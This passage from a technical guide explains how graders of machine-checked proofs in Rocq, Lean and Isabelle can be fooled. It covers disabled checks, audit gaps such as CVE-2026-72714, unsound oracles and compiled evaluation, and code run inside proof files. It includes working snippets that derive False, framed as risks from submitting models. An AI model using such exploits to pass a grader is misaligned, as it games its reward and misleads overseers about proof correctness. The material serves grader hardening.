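The settings are useful during development. For example, an author can turn off guard checking to try out a function before proving that it terminates. In the forum thread *Is it possible to define a cbn-able universe cast*, a user who sometimes ran into universe constraints wanted a function that moves a type to a lower universe level. A reply explained that Rocq still works out constraints when universe checking is off, but ignores any that fail. Without the constraints, Rocq would create huge numbers of levels and become very slow. These uses don't justify leaving such a setting in a finished proof unless the project already relies on it.

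`Print Typing Flags` displays the current state of the checks. After `Unset Guard Checking`, it prints `check_guarded: false` and shows the other two checks as true. This isn't much use to a grader, because it doesn't show whether the checks were on for earlier definitions. In the example with `f`, the author turns guard checking back on right after the definition, so `Print Typing Flags` at the end of the file shows every check as on. A definition with `bypass_check` doesn't change the displayed state.

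`Print Assumptions` works better because Rocq stores the state of the checks with each definition. The command follows a theorem's dependencies and prints a message for each dependency that Rocq accepted with a check turned off. These messages appear under the heading "Axioms:", but they don't have the usual form of a name, a colon and a statement. A grader that looks only for lines in that form could skip them and report that the theorem uses no forbidden axioms. It should reject any line it doesn't recognise.

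### When the audit loses the record

The audit can miss an unchecked definition if the stored record disappears. Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, the developers' list of serious bugs, describes three such cases.

Starting in Coq 8.11, an author could turn off a check inside a section, and `Print Assumptions` no longer reported the unsafe definitions after the section closed. Anton Trunov found the problem, and the developers fixed it in version 8.14 by forbidding changes to these settings inside sections. Coq's regression test *bug_14317.v* checks that `Unset Guard Checking` fails there.

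According to the list, the other two cases are unfixed in Coq 8.20. Both involve functors, which are modules that take another module as a parameter. Jason Gross found one case, in which the functor's author marks something in the parameter with `Parameter Inline`. When someone applies the functor to an actual module, Rocq copies the definition from that module into the result. According to *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*, by the security company VulnCheck, the copy loses the record that universe checking was off. The module can therefore contain a proof of False, and `Print Assumptions` still reports a theorem that uses the copy as "Closed under the global context". VulnCheck lists versions up to 9.2.0 as affected. Gaëtan Gilbert, a Rocq developer, found the other case, in which an author turns universe checking off while applying a functor.

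Coq's developers rate the risk of both functor cases as moderate for people who don't use the separate checker `rocqchk`, which rejects the resulting files. For each definition, `rocqchk` runs the checks recorded as on, so it finds the problem when a check was turned off but wrongly recorded as on.

### CVE-2026-72714

A fourth case became public on 24 August 2026 as CVE-2026-72714 in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* credits it to Gilbert and Jonathan Brossard. In this case, universe checking appears to be back on before the definition that proves False.

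The problem arises because Rocq keeps two copies of the universe setting, one in a global flag that users can query and the other in the universe graph. *Module UGraph*, the documentation for that part of the kernel, explains that when the graph's copy turns checking off, any test of whether one level may be below another succeeds, and the graph may ignore contradictory constraints.

According to VulnCheck, the failure happens as follows:

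1. Inside a module, the file uses the command `Local Unset Universe Checking`. Both copies now have universe checking off, as intended.
2. The module ends. The setting was local, so Rocq turns the global flag back on, but it leaves the graph's copy unchanged.
3. Later in the file, the author writes out Hurkens' paradox. The kernel asks the graph whether the levels are acceptable, and the graph approves them all.
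4. The result is a proof of False, from which any theorem follows.

`Test Universe Checking`, which queries only this setting, reports that universe checking is on. `Print Typing Flags` presumably does too, since it also displays the global flag. `Print Assumptions` prints "Closed under the global context", probably because Rocq copies the global flag into its record for each new definition, so the record for the false proof shows universe checking as on. The proof uses no axioms, plugins or unsafe features.

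VulnCheck rates the flaw's severity as medium, 6.8 out of 10. The score accounts for the attack being local and requiring a user to do something, such as compile the attacker's file. That requirement is less of an obstacle with a grader, which compiles every file a model submits. OffSeq's page on the flaw, *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), records public exploit code but no known use in an attack.

It is harder to establish which version fixes the bug. The August entries in two vulnerability databases, OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-72714 Detail*, state that no fix is available, and OffSeq still listed no fixed version on 21 November. The best evidence for a fix is a ticket from the Linux distribution Fedora, Vasilev's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026), which lists packages of Rocq 9.3.0 as the fixed version and was closed on 6 October.

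This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fedora named the same packages in another ticket by Vasilev (2026), about a bug in the guard check itself, while VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* lists only versions before 9.2.0 as affected by that bug. The field therefore shows which packages Fedora shipped, and the fix may have arrived in a different version. The timing is compatible with a fix in 9.3.0, since the final release was about a month away when gares (2026) announced a test version on the Rocq forum on 24 July. Rocq 9.3.0 is probably the first fixed version, but a grader's operator should run the public exploit in an isolated environment to confirm that the installed version rejects it.

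A grader can also block this attack without relying on a fix, because the file has to turn off universe checking. The grader should reject any submission that changes one of the three settings or uses `bypass_check`, and apply the same rule to every imported file the model could edit. It should parse the commands to find these changes, since Rocq allows extra spaces and comments between the words of a setting. For ProsaBuddy, Liu and colleagues allow only proof steps and queries in a proof body, which already excludes these commands there. If a trusted library needs one of the settings, the grader can compile that library in advance and allow the specific audit messages it causes.

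### Lean: no guard check to turn off

Lean has no setting for guard checking because its kernel has no guard check. When a user writes a recursive function for use in proofs, Lean translates it into simpler parts before passing it to the kernel. If each recursive call receives a part of the original argument, Lean uses a recursor, a function like `nat_ind` that the kernel generates for each data type. Otherwise, Lean looks for a quantity that decreases with every call and a proof that it does, then builds the function from a library definition that also uses a recursor.

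Lean accepts the Ackermann function this way because it finds that either the first number decreases, or the first stays the same and the second decreases. It rejects `f` because nothing decreases. A bug in the translation might produce a term that the kernel rejects or a function that doesn't do what the user intended. But it can't give the kernel a function that calls itself forever, because the kernel has no construct for unrestricted recursion.

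Programs such as servers may need to run indefinitely, so Lean lets programmers mark a function as `partial`. Lean compiles the recursive code but gives the kernel only a constant of the function's type, with its definition hidden. Lean first requires evidence that this type has at least one element. A `partial` version of `f` fails because its type, `Nat → False`, has no elements.

The `unsafe` keyword removes that requirement and also lets data types violate positivity, so a user can define both `f` and `bad`. The kernel marks such definitions and rejects any theorem or ordinary definition that mentions them, so the contradiction can't get into a proof.

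Lean's kernel, like Rocq's, checks positivity and universe levels for ordinary data types, but it has no setting to turn off either check separately. Lean does have a much broader option, `debug.skipKernelTC`, which adds theorems and definitions without the kernel's type check. The option's description warns that it may compromise soundness.

Turning on this option isn't enough to prove False, because Lean's elaborator and most tactics also check types as they build a proof. But some tactics leave part of this checking to the kernel. For example, `decide +kernel` proves a statement by having the kernel run a test and confirm that the answer is "true", so nothing confirms the answer if the kernel's check is off. A file's own tactic code can also build a wrong proof term directly.

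`#print axioms` doesn't show that `debug.skipKernelTC` was on, because it lists only the axioms that a proof term uses, and a wrong term need not use any. Rocq's settings are easier to audit because they normally leave a record with each definition. For Lean, a grader should reject the option wherever a model could set it, including the project's build options, and have a kernel recheck the stored proof in a separate process.

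### Isabelle: circular definitions

Isabelle/HOL doesn't need universe levels, because its types can't belong to other types, so a user can't write that the type of all types belongs to itself. Recursive functions and data types don't need special checks in the kernel either, because programs outside the kernel derive them from simpler definitions.

Suppose a user tries to define f by the equation f n = f n + 1 on the natural numbers. If Isabelle accepted the equation, subtracting f n from both sides would give 0 = 1. The command `fun` must prove termination before it provides the equation. It does so automatically for the Ackermann function but fails for f. The command `function` lets the user postpone the termination proof, but until the proof is done, the equation is conditional on f terminating on n. Since f terminates on no input, the conditional equation is true and harmless.

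Isabelle also rejects a data type whose constructor takes a function from that type to truth values, which Cantor's theorem rules out. Even if a bug made the data type program attempt the construction, the program could not get the theorems it needs from the kernel.

Isabelle's corresponding weak point was in ordinary definitions. The kernel adds each definition as an axiom, so it must first check that the definition isn't circular. This would be easy if users had to define each constant when they introduced it, because the definition could then mention only older constants. But Isabelle also supports overloading, which lets a user declare a constant first and define it later, separately for each type. For example, 0 can have one definition for integers and another for matrices.

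Because Isabelle lets users declare a constant before defining it, definitions can be circular. Suppose a user declares two truth values, b and c, then defines b as c and c as "not b". Neither definition mentions the constant it defines, but together they make c equal to "not c". In 2005 Steven Obua showed that Isabelle's checks missed circular definitions created by overloading. Obua wrote a new check that traced the dependencies among constants.

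This check didn't follow dependencies through types. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu used that gap to derive a contradiction in Isabelle, which they described in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015). Their example uses a type definition, or `typedef`, which creates a new type from a non-empty set of existing values:

1. Declare a truth value c without defining it yet.
2. Create a type T from the set containing True and c. The set is non-empty because it contains True.
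3. Define c as "T has two different elements".

If c is true, the set contains only True, so T has one element and c is false. If c is false, the set contains both True and False, so T has two elements and c is true. The definitions of c and T depend on each other, but the old check followed only constants and missed the cycle.

Kunčar and Popescu proposed tracking constants and types together. They proved that non-overlapping definitions can't introduce a contradiction if no chain of dependencies is infinite. Isabelle adopted a check of this kind in its 2016 release, and a `typedef` that depends on overloaded constants now has to be marked `overloaded`.

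Before the repair, `thm_oracles` would not have revealed the problem, because it does not list axioms. As in CVE-2026-72714, the system accepted something it should have rejected, and the audit showed nothing unusual.

Isabelle has no switches for termination or positivity like those in Rocq, but it has one for circular definitions. Inside an `overloading` block, the author can mark a definition as `unchecked`, which turns off its dependency check. Isabelle's manual describes this as occasionally useful for unusual kinds of overloading and leaves it to the user to avoid mistakes. This option makes the circular definitions of b and c possible again, and `thm_oracles` still lists nothing.

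A model that can write only the proof body can't use `unchecked`, because that option belongs to an `overloading` block, which is a theory-level command. If the model may also write definitions, comparing axioms before and after the submission gives little protection, because each circular equation looks like a normal definition. The grader should parse the submission for `unchecked` and reject any definition that uses it.

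## Deciding which computations outside the kernel to trust

Some proofs consist mostly of calculation. For example, a compiled program can check that 1,000,003 is prime by trying every divisor from 2 to 1,000 in well under a millisecond. A proof assistant that justifies each division by rules of logic takes far longer, and it may never finish a search through billions of cases. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle therefore all offer ways to run a fast program and use its answer, and a grader has to decide which of these still count as proof.

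The usual technique, proof by reflection, starts with a test written as a function, for example one that returns true if no number from 2 up to the square root of n divides n. The author proves once that any n above 1 is prime if the test returns true. After that, proving a particular number prime only requires running the test. The kernels of Rocq and Lean can do that computation. Isabelle's kernel can't, so Isabelle either breaks the computation into many small inferences or uses an oracle.

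### How an Isabelle oracle makes a theorem

*simplified oracle interface* (wenzelm, 2008), a source change by Makarius Wenzel, introduced Isabelle's present interface for registering oracles. `Thm.add_oracle` takes a function that returns propositions and produces one that returns theorems, each tagged with the oracle's name. Isabelle checks only that each proposition is well formed.

The Isabelle Cookbook's *Writing an Oracle* offers the mechanism to readers who want a fast decision procedure and "do not care whether it is sound". Its example handles formulas made only of equivalences, such as p = (q = p) = q. Slightly simplified, the oracle looks like this:

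```
oracle iff_oracle = ‹fn goal =>
  if decide (translate goal) then goal else error "no proof"›
```

`translate` writes the goal as a string in the solver's input format, and `decide` runs the solver. If the solver returns true, the oracle returns the goal unchanged and the kernel turns it into a theorem. A few more lines wrap the oracle in a proof method, so a user can write `by iff_oracle` as they would any other proof.

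The solver can give a wrong answer, but Isabelle's reference manual also lists the translation between the two logical settings as a typical source of errors. If `translate` dropped a "not", the solver's answer would be correct for the translated statement but might be wrong for the original.

Some oracles are also correct only when the right code calls them. Isabelle's code generation manual gives an oracle for divisibility that takes a truth value and a formula and returns the theorem that the formula has that truth value. The intended caller computes the truth value first. Other code could pass in "true" with "7 divides 5" and get a false theorem, so the manual defines the oracle in a local ML block that other code can't reach.

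### Four ways to compute in Isabelle

The proof method `simp` runs Isabelle's simplifier. The method `code_simp` runs the simplifier with the proved equations that Isabelle uses to generate programs. Both work through kernel inferences, so neither needs an oracle.

`eval` translates the functions in the goal into an ML program, compiles it, and runs it. It works only on goals without free variables. If the program returns true, an oracle supplies the theorem. Isabelle's *File code_runtime.ML* registers this oracle as `holds_by_evaluation`. An older edition of Isabelle's manual recommends `eval` for speed but warns of "a layered stack of code to be trusted". A reply in the Isabelle community's chat suggested `eval` for using a computed result in a proof, or `code_simp` to avoid the oracle, though `code_simp` would be much slower on large computations.

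`normalization` also compiles the functions to ML, but it can handle variables. For example, *A compiled implementation of normalisation by evaluation* (Aehlig, Haftmann and Nipkow, 2012) reverses the list [a, b, c] to [c, b, a], where a, b and c are variables. The method's oracle is `normalization_by_evaluation`.

The code that `eval` trusts includes the user's own configuration. By default, Isabelle translates a function according to its proved equations. The command `code_printing` replaces that translation with any ML text the user provides, and nothing checks that the two agree:

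```
definition no :: bool where "no = False"
code_printing constant no ⇀ (Eval) "true"

theorem one_is_zero: "1 = (0::nat)"
proof -
  have no by eval
  then show ?thesis by (simp add: no_def)
qed
```

In the logic, `no` is False, but the compiled program replaces it with `true`, so `eval` proves `no` and the simplifier derives 1 = 0 from the contradiction. `thm_oracles` lists `holds_by_evaluation`, just as it would for a legitimate use of `eval`. The proof fails with `code_simp` instead of `eval`, because `code_simp` uses the definition of `no`.

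Isabelle's libraries need such replacements, for instance to represent integers by ML's built-in integers, but Isabelle's code generation manual advises users to avoid writing their own because users can introduce subtle errors without noticing. A model that can write only a proof body can't use `code_printing`, which is a theory-level command, but it can still use any replacement in the imported libraries.

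The ML compiler can also cause errors. Matichuk (2025), in *Incorrect result from signed right-shift when using Code_Target_Numeral*, reported that a test version of Isabelle shifted the 32-bit number 0x80000010 right by five places and got 0xFC000001 instead of 0xFC000000. Matichuk traced the error to Poly/ML, the compiler that Isabelle runs on. It appeared only with a library that maps Isabelle's integers to Poly/ML's.

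Peter Lammich, another Isabelle user, pointed out in the thread that the fault could make `eval` malfunction. Makarius (2025) replied that the faulty compiler version would not be in the final release. According to *Release Candidates for Isabelle2025-1* (2025), a test release included a corrected version three days after Matichuk's report.

Isabelle's kernel runs on Poly/ML too, so even a cautious auditor has to trust the compiler. But the kernel uses only a small part of the language in fairly fixed ways, whereas `eval` lets a prover model choose the functions and their inputs. A model could therefore trigger a compiler bug that ordinary kernel inferences never would.

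### The derivation of False through `normalization`

In February 2025 a derivation of False showed that `normalization` was unsound. It works in four steps:

1. Isabelle translates each function in the goal into an ML function that operates on a single data type of values. A value can be a constant, a variable or a function.
2. The ML compiler compiles these functions and runs them on the goal.
3. Isabelle turns the result back into a formula and works out its types.
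4. The oracle returns the theorem that the goal equals the result. If the result is True, the goal is proved.

*tuned NEWS* (wenzelm, 2025), an edited version of the release notes, attributes false positives in `normalization` to "incomplete handling of polymorphism". A polymorphic constant can be used at many types, and its value may differ between them. For example, a constant that gives the number of elements of a type is 2 for the truth values and 1 for a type with a single element. If the evaluator keeps the constant's name but drops the type, the false equation between these two values looks like x = x and can simplify to True.

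The source code suggests that types were lost in this way. In the 2014 version of *Tools/nbe.ML* (Aehlig, Nipkow and Haftmann, 2014), a constant's value consists of a number that identifies the constant and a list of arguments. By July 2025, in *src/Tools/nbe.ML* (Aehlig, Nipkow and Haftmann, 2025), the value also includes the types at which the constant is used, and two constants count as the same only if those types match. *restored type reconstruction for nbe* (haftmann, 2025) had changed the third step in April, although its description doesn't mention soundness.

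The release notes entry is newer than Isabelle2025 (March 2025), so the first official release with the correction should be Isabelle2025-1 (December 2025). A grader that runs Isabelle2025 or an older release should reject any theorem that depends on `normalization_by_evaluation`.

Aehlig and Nipkow (2008), in *Normalization by Evaluation*, had proved in Isabelle that any result this method of evaluation returns is equivalent to the input. Their theorem is about a mathematical model of the evaluator. The program that users ran also had to do things the model didn't, such as recovering types, and the proof evidently didn't cover them.

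### Sledgehammer and `smt`: search outside, prove inside

Sledgehammer sends a goal and many library facts to external automatic provers, which look for a proof. Isabelle doesn't accept their answer as a theorem, so they aren't used as oracles. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow, 2025) explains that Sledgehammer typically finds a list of lemmas, and Metis, a prover inside Isabelle, then tries to prove the goal with them. The user gets a line such as `by (metis add.commute add_0)`. When Isabelle builds the file, it runs only Metis, and the kernel checks Metis's steps.

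If an external prover makes a mistake, Metis will normally fail to find a proof. Metis is weaker than the external provers and sometimes runs out of time, so the user may lose a correct proof, but can't end up with a false theorem. Bartl and colleagues try to recover some of the lost proofs by working out which values a proof needs for the variables in each lemma.

Isabelle once had oracles for external provers. In the 2008 source code that wenzelm changed, a tactic wrote the negated goal to a file and an oracle ran Vampire, E or SPASS on it. If the prover reported success, the oracle returned False as a theorem, without recording that it followed from the negated goal. Only the surrounding tactic connected the result to the right goal. Someone had already asked in a code comment whether these methods were still useful.

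The `smt` method lies between these two designs. SMT solvers decide formulas that combine logic with theories such as arithmetic. By default, `smt` gets a proof from the solver and replays it through the kernel, so the theorem has no oracle mark. The option `smt_oracle` skips the replay and accepts the solver's result, which leaves an oracle in the audit. A model can turn this option on inside a proof by writing `using [[smt_oracle]]`, so a grader can't rely on the default.

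Replay takes time, and it can fail even when the solver's answer was correct. Unlike a Metis proof, an `smt` proof normally needs the solver at every build. *Release Candidates for Isabelle2026* (Makarius, 2026) reports that the third release candidate shipped the solver Z3 for several platforms but not for Linux on ARM processors. A grader on such a machine could reject a correct proof because the solver is missing.

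### Rocq: fast evaluators in the trusted base

Rocq's kernel has an ordinary evaluator and two faster ones. `vm_compute` translates a term into bytecode, simple instructions for a virtual machine built into Rocq. `native_compute` translates the term into an OCaml program, compiles that to machine code, and loads the result into the running process. Compilation takes time, so `native_compute` saves time only on long computations.

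Both can be used in a proof by reflection:

```
Theorem big_prime : prime 1000003.
Proof. apply prime_test_correct. vm_compute. reflexivity. Qed.
```

Here `prime_test_correct` is the theorem that a number is prime if `prime_test` returns `true`. The proof term contains an annotation that makes the kernel use the virtual machine when it compares `prime_test 1000003` with `true`. At `Qed` the kernel runs the computation again and accepts the proof if the result is `true`.

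`Print Assumptions` shows nothing for `vm_compute` or `native_compute`, because Rocq treats the computation as part of type checking and adds no axiom. An error in the virtual machine is therefore an error in the kernel. In old versions of Coq, the virtual machine confused the constructors of data types with more than 255 constructors, which was enough to prove False. `native_compute` also adds the OCaml compiler and the files it writes to the trusted base. Audits in Isabelle and Lean, by contrast, flag compiled evaluation.

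Searching the submission for `vm_compute` doesn't reveal every use of the virtual machine, because the arithmetic tactic `lia` also marks its proof terms for evaluation there. A grader can instead disable the evaluators from the command line. With `-native-compiler no`, `native_compute` falls back on the virtual machine, and with `-bytecode-compiler no`, the kernel uses its ordinary evaluator. Proofs that depend on long computations may then time out.

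`Print Assumptions` does report the use of primitive integers and arrays. Rocq's ordinary natural numbers need over a million nested constructors to represent 1,000,003. The primitive type `int` instead uses the processor's arithmetic on 63-bit numbers, and primitive arrays give fast access to stored values. These operations have no definition in Rocq's logic, so the library states their laws as axioms, such as the law that two integers are equal if the equality test returns true. Even for the theorem 1 − 1 = 0 on these integers, `Print Assumptions` lists the type `int`, the operations in use, and any of these axioms that the proof uses.

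A grader that requires "Closed under the global context" will reject all of these theorems. If the task needs primitive integers, the allowlist has to contain their operations and laws with their exact statements. Lean's kernel also uses fast built-in arithmetic, for natural numbers of any size, but `#print axioms` doesn't list it.

A plugin that returns a proof term stays outside the trusted base, like any other tactic code. For example, suppose `lia` is given the contradictory hypotheses x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 2. It searches for a way to combine them and finds that rewriting the second as −x ≥ −2 and adding the two gives 0 ≥ 1. It passes these steps to a checker written and proved correct in Rocq, and the kernel runs the checker. If a bug in the search code produces wrong steps, the checker rejects them.

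A plugin could instead call an outside solver and, if the solver reports that the goal holds, declare the goal as an axiom. This is the Rocq counterpart of an Isabelle oracle. `Print Assumptions` then shows the axiom's name and full statement. If a plugin returns a complete proof term, `Print Assumptions` lists only the axioms that term uses.

### Lean: `native_decide` and the string that was too long

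Lean's `decide` proves a statement by having the kernel evaluate a test. `native_decide` runs the test as compiled code and, if the result is true, relies on an axiom to accept it. Older Lean versions used the general axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` for this. Newer versions add a separate axiom for each use, such as `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` in the example by Trail of Bits.

An allowlist of Lean's three standard axioms rejects both forms. Permitting `native_decide` is harder with the newer form, because a grader can't list the axiom names in advance. Accepting every name that contains `native_decide` would leave the same gap as accepting any axiom named `classic` in Rocq, so the grader would have to confirm that each axiom actually records the result of a test.

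Even then, the compiled code may not match the logical definition. Lean's attribute `implemented_by` tells the compiler to replace one function with another and requires no proof that they agree, much like `code_printing` in Isabelle:

```
def yes : Bool := true

@[implemented_by yes]
def no : Bool := false

theorem no_is_yes : no = true := by native_decide
theorem bad : False := absurd no_is_yes (by decide)
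```

The compiled test uses `yes` and returns true, while the kernel unfolds `no` and gets false. `#print axioms bad` lists the axiom from `native_decide` but not `implemented_by`. The attribute lets programmers give a function a simple definition for proofs and a fast one for running. It can't affect a theorem that the kernel checks without compiled code.

The compiler can cause the same mismatch even when nothing in the file is at fault. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, defined a 64-bit number as 2^64 − 1. `decide +kernel` correctly proved that it equals 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, but `native_decide` proved that it equals 1. Together, the two results gave a proof of False. Irving's unit tests for an interval arithmetic library had caught the error, as well as an earlier one involving the same type. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, fixed it within hours, remarked that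 even compiling `0 - x` would have exposed it, and suggested testing the code generator on random programs.

The "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem by Trail of Bits used a similar contradiction. The fault was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a request for one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire string. The proof could therefore use Lean's ordinary evaluator to show that the piece was empty, and native evaluation to show that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction.

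The fault was in the native code for this one string function. The kernel worked correctly, because the contradiction follows from the axiom that `native_decide` had added. The error affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed a memory-safety problem in the function about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. Version 4.34.0-rc1 includes the correction.

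This fault is more worrying for a grader than the `implemented_by` example because it needs no suspicious attribute. A model that can write only the proof could have used it. Trail of Bits found it while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6, so finding such mismatches no longer requires a human specialist in Lean's compiler.

### Forbid, mark or demand a certificate

The audits give a grader different amounts of information about each method, apart from any axioms that the proof uses for other reasons:

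| Method | What does the computing | What the audit shows |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle: `simp`, `code_simp`, `metis` | Kernel inferences | Nothing |
| Isabelle: `normalization` | Compiled ML code | `normalization_by_evaluation` |
| Isabelle: `eval` | Compiled ML code | `holds_by_evaluation` |
| Isabelle: `smt` | Outside solver, then kernel inferences | Nothing |
| Isabelle: `smt` with `smt_oracle` | Outside solver | An oracle |
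| Rocq: `vm_compute` | Virtual machine in the kernel | Nothing |
| Rocq: `native_compute` | Compiled OCaml code | Nothing |
| Rocq: primitive integers and arrays | Built-in operations | Types, operations and laws |
| Rocq: plugin that returns a proof term | Plugin, then kernel | Nothing |
| Rocq: plugin that assumes the result | Plugin or outside solver | The assumed statement |
| Lean: `decide` | Kernel | Nothing |
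| Lean: `native_decide` | Compiled code | An axiom |

The simplest policy is to forbid compiled evaluation. In Isabelle, the grader rejects any theorem that depends on an oracle, and in Lean, any theorem that depends on an axiom outside the standard three. In Rocq, the grader turns off the native compiler at startup. How many provable theorems this rules out depends on the tasks. Many proofs use `eval` or `native_decide` only for convenience, and `code_simp` or `decide +kernel` would also work, but more slowly. Theorems whose only known proofs need a very long computation can't be proved under this policy, and some borderline proofs will exceed the time limit.

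Turning off Rocq's virtual machine as well seems too strict for routine grading, because it would slow down `lia`, which many ordinary proofs use. For an important result, a final check with the virtual machine off is worth the extra time.

A grader can allow these methods and mark each theorem with the oracle or axiom it depends on, so that someone can decide later whether to believe it. This keeps all the theorems and makes checking fast. It works for a library that people maintain, where a false result would probably surface. It works poorly for a training reward, which has to be assigned before anyone can decide. Each marked theorem also depends on the compiler being correct for inputs that the model chose. If a grader does allow `eval`, it should at least reject new `code_printing` commands and, in Lean, new uses of `implemented_by`.

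An outside program can do the hard search and return a certificate, which is evidence that the kernel can check quickly. This gives much of the speed without the extra trust. Isabelle's code generation manual gives an example for exact division of positive integers. To simplify 91 div 7, compiled code computes the quotient 13. Isabelle puts 13 and 7 into a proved theorem, (r × s) div s = r, and its simplifier multiplies them to get 91. The result is the theorem 91 div 7 = 13, with no oracle. If the compiled code had returned 12, Isabelle would have obtained 84 div 7 = 12, which is true but doesn't simplify 91 div 7.

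Other problems need different certificates. Two factors greater than 1 are enough to show that a number is not prime. Certificates for primes also exist, and for large numbers they are much quicker to check than trial division. But somebody has to write a checker for each kind of problem and prove it correct, and some problems have no short certificate. When a solver has searched an enormous number of cases and found nothing, the record of that search may take hours to check.

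For training in Isabelle or Lean, the best default is to forbid oracles and compiled evaluation, then add certificate checkers for the kinds of problem where this rule causes many valid proofs to fail. A grader's operator can estimate how many fail by running a set of known correct proofs with and without the rule and counting the rejections and timeouts.

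## Preventing code in a proof file from altering the check

The audits described so far all run after the proof assistant has processed the submission. Processing a file can mean running code that the model wrote, and that code may change what an audit prints. *First_Steps*, a chapter of a tutorial on programming Isabelle, contains a harmless example:

```
lemma test: "True"
ML_prf ‹writeln "Trivial!"›
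oops
```

`ML_prf` runs ML code in the middle of a proof, and that code can use `writeln` to print a message such as "Trivial!" among Isabelle's own messages, although no proof step produced it. A grader that searches the printed output for a sign of success may therefore find text that the model put there, and such code can do more harm than printing a message.

### What a submission can run

Isabelle is written in ML, and its developers treat ML as an ordinary tool for users. An older edition of Isabelle's implementation manual describes commands such as `ML` and `setup` as a "window" to the ML compiler. `ML` runs code written in the theory file, and `setup` applies an ML function that changes the current theory. The developers built Isabelle/HOL using such commands, so they can't simply remove them.

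An interface that accepts only a proof body blocks the theory-level commands `ML` and `setup`, but not `ML_prf`. According to manual text by wenzelm, definitions made with `ML_prf` last for the whole proof body, and the code can manipulate the surrounding proof context. All this ML code runs in the same process as the kernel and can read and write files and start other programs.

Rocq keeps its tactic languages separate from OCaml, the language Rocq is written in. A Rocq source file can define new tactics in Ltac or Ltac2 that inspect goals, build terms, loop and print messages, but they can't open files or start programs. Some ordinary commands do write files, including, according to Rocq's manual, program extraction, `Print Universes` and `Redirect`, which saves another command's output.

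General-purpose code gets into Rocq through plugins. *The Rocq Prover Build Language*, from the manual of the common build tool Dune, defines a plugin as an OCaml library that Rocq can load at run time. The command `Declare ML Module` loads a plugin, which Rocq finds by its library name, as Rocq's *Module Mltop* explains. The compiled library must already be on the disk, so a model that submits only a source file can load plugins the grader's operator installed but can't add its own. An agent with a whole repository may be able to write OCaml code and a build file, and the build will compile and load the plugin.

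A hostile Rocq plugin can bypass the kernel because it runs in the same process, so the Rocq manual's assurance that plugin bugs are harmless doesn't cover it. The manual acknowledges this in its description of Rocq's separate checker, where it warns that custom tactics may contain ill-typed code and produce incorrect compiled files.

Lean users write tactics, notation and commands in Lean itself, and Lean runs these programs, called metaprograms, as it reads the file. Lean's guide to validating proofs warns that metaprograms can perform arbitrary actions. Building a hostile library without protection can compromise the whole machine, and no later check on that machine can then be trusted.

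| | Isabelle | Rocq | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of code in the submitted text | ML | Ltac, Ltac2 | Lean |
| Access to files and other programs | Yes | Only through certain commands that write files | Yes |
| Code inside a proof body | `ML_prf`, `tactic` | Tactic programs | `run_tac` |
| Separately compiled code | Not needed | OCaml plugins | Not needed |
| Shares a process with the kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes |

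In the Rocq forum post *Surveying kernel vulnerabilities via non-proof term ways*, Hu asked whether other proof assistants share Lean's exposure to malicious tactics that prove a falsehood without adding an axiom. The growing use of AI agents prompted the question. Hu was inclined to believe that Rocq's design prevents this, but had no experience writing plugins. Hu's guess is mostly right if the model submits only Rocq source text, but not if it can also supply a plugin.

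### The 2015 debate over Isabelle

In September 2015, Isabelle's users argued about code execution in a mailing-list thread on Kunčar and Popescu's circular definitions, which at that time still gave a proof of False. Tjark Weber of Uppsala University saw a more fundamental problem. He wrote that proof assistants had developed among users who normally act in good faith, and that few people outside a small community understood that Isabelle theories "are not actually machine-checked proofs".

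Weber gave the example of a theory file that supposedly proves Fermat's Last Theorem. He argued that no machine can decide whether it does, because the file may contain ML code, in which case nobody can trust what Isabelle appears to do while processing it. He added that other proof assistants with powerful proof languages have the same problem.

Paulson didn't dispute the facts. He wrote that people usually check a development by running `isabelle build` and looking at the output, and that every system in the LCF tradition allows arbitrary code execution. Using a proof assistant therefore doesn't remove the need to trust the person who made the proof. He said none of the developers was writing software with "the remotest claim to satisfying any sort of security requirement".

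Weber's wording is too strong for a theory written in good faith, since the kernel does carry out every inference in it. His point is that Isabelle's output alone doesn't show whether a theory was written in good faith or to deceive. Paulson's answer is reasonable among colleagues, who know each other and can ask questions. A grader doesn't have those reasons for trust, so in grading, Paulson's answer supports Weber's conclusion.

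Wenzel wanted to get away from a simple division into consistent and inconsistent systems. He rated six systems in seven categories, on a scale from 0 to three pluses. Three of the categories matter most for code execution:

| System | Small critical code | Implementation language | Theorem kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge LCF | +++ | +++ | +++ |
| HOL88 | +++ | +++ | +++ |
| HOL4 | ++ | ++ | +++ |
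| HOL Light | +++ | + | +++ |
| Isabelle/HOL | + | +++ | ++ |
| Coq | + | +++ | ++ |

HOL88, HOL4 and HOL Light are LCF-style systems for the same family of logics as Isabelle/HOL. Wenzel rated the implementation language separately because even a formally proved kernel is unreliable if users can tamper with it from an unsafe language. HOL Light has a small kernel, but it runs in OCaml, where strings were mutable at the time and integers could overflow without an error. Mutable strings are dangerous if a program can keep a reference to a constant's name and change it after the kernel has proved a theorem about that constant. OCaml later made strings immutable by default. HOL4 lost a point because its users work directly at the prompt of an ML system, where an interrupt or a second thread can disturb a module's internal state.

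Wenzel gave Isabelle's language the top score of three pluses because Isabelle manages its own ML compiler, threads and signals. He was rating his own system, though he invited the developers of the other systems to correct him. The top score also did not resolve Weber's objection. Wenzel noted that Isabelle could do more to isolate user code from raw system access, but said that this would deserve a fourth plus.

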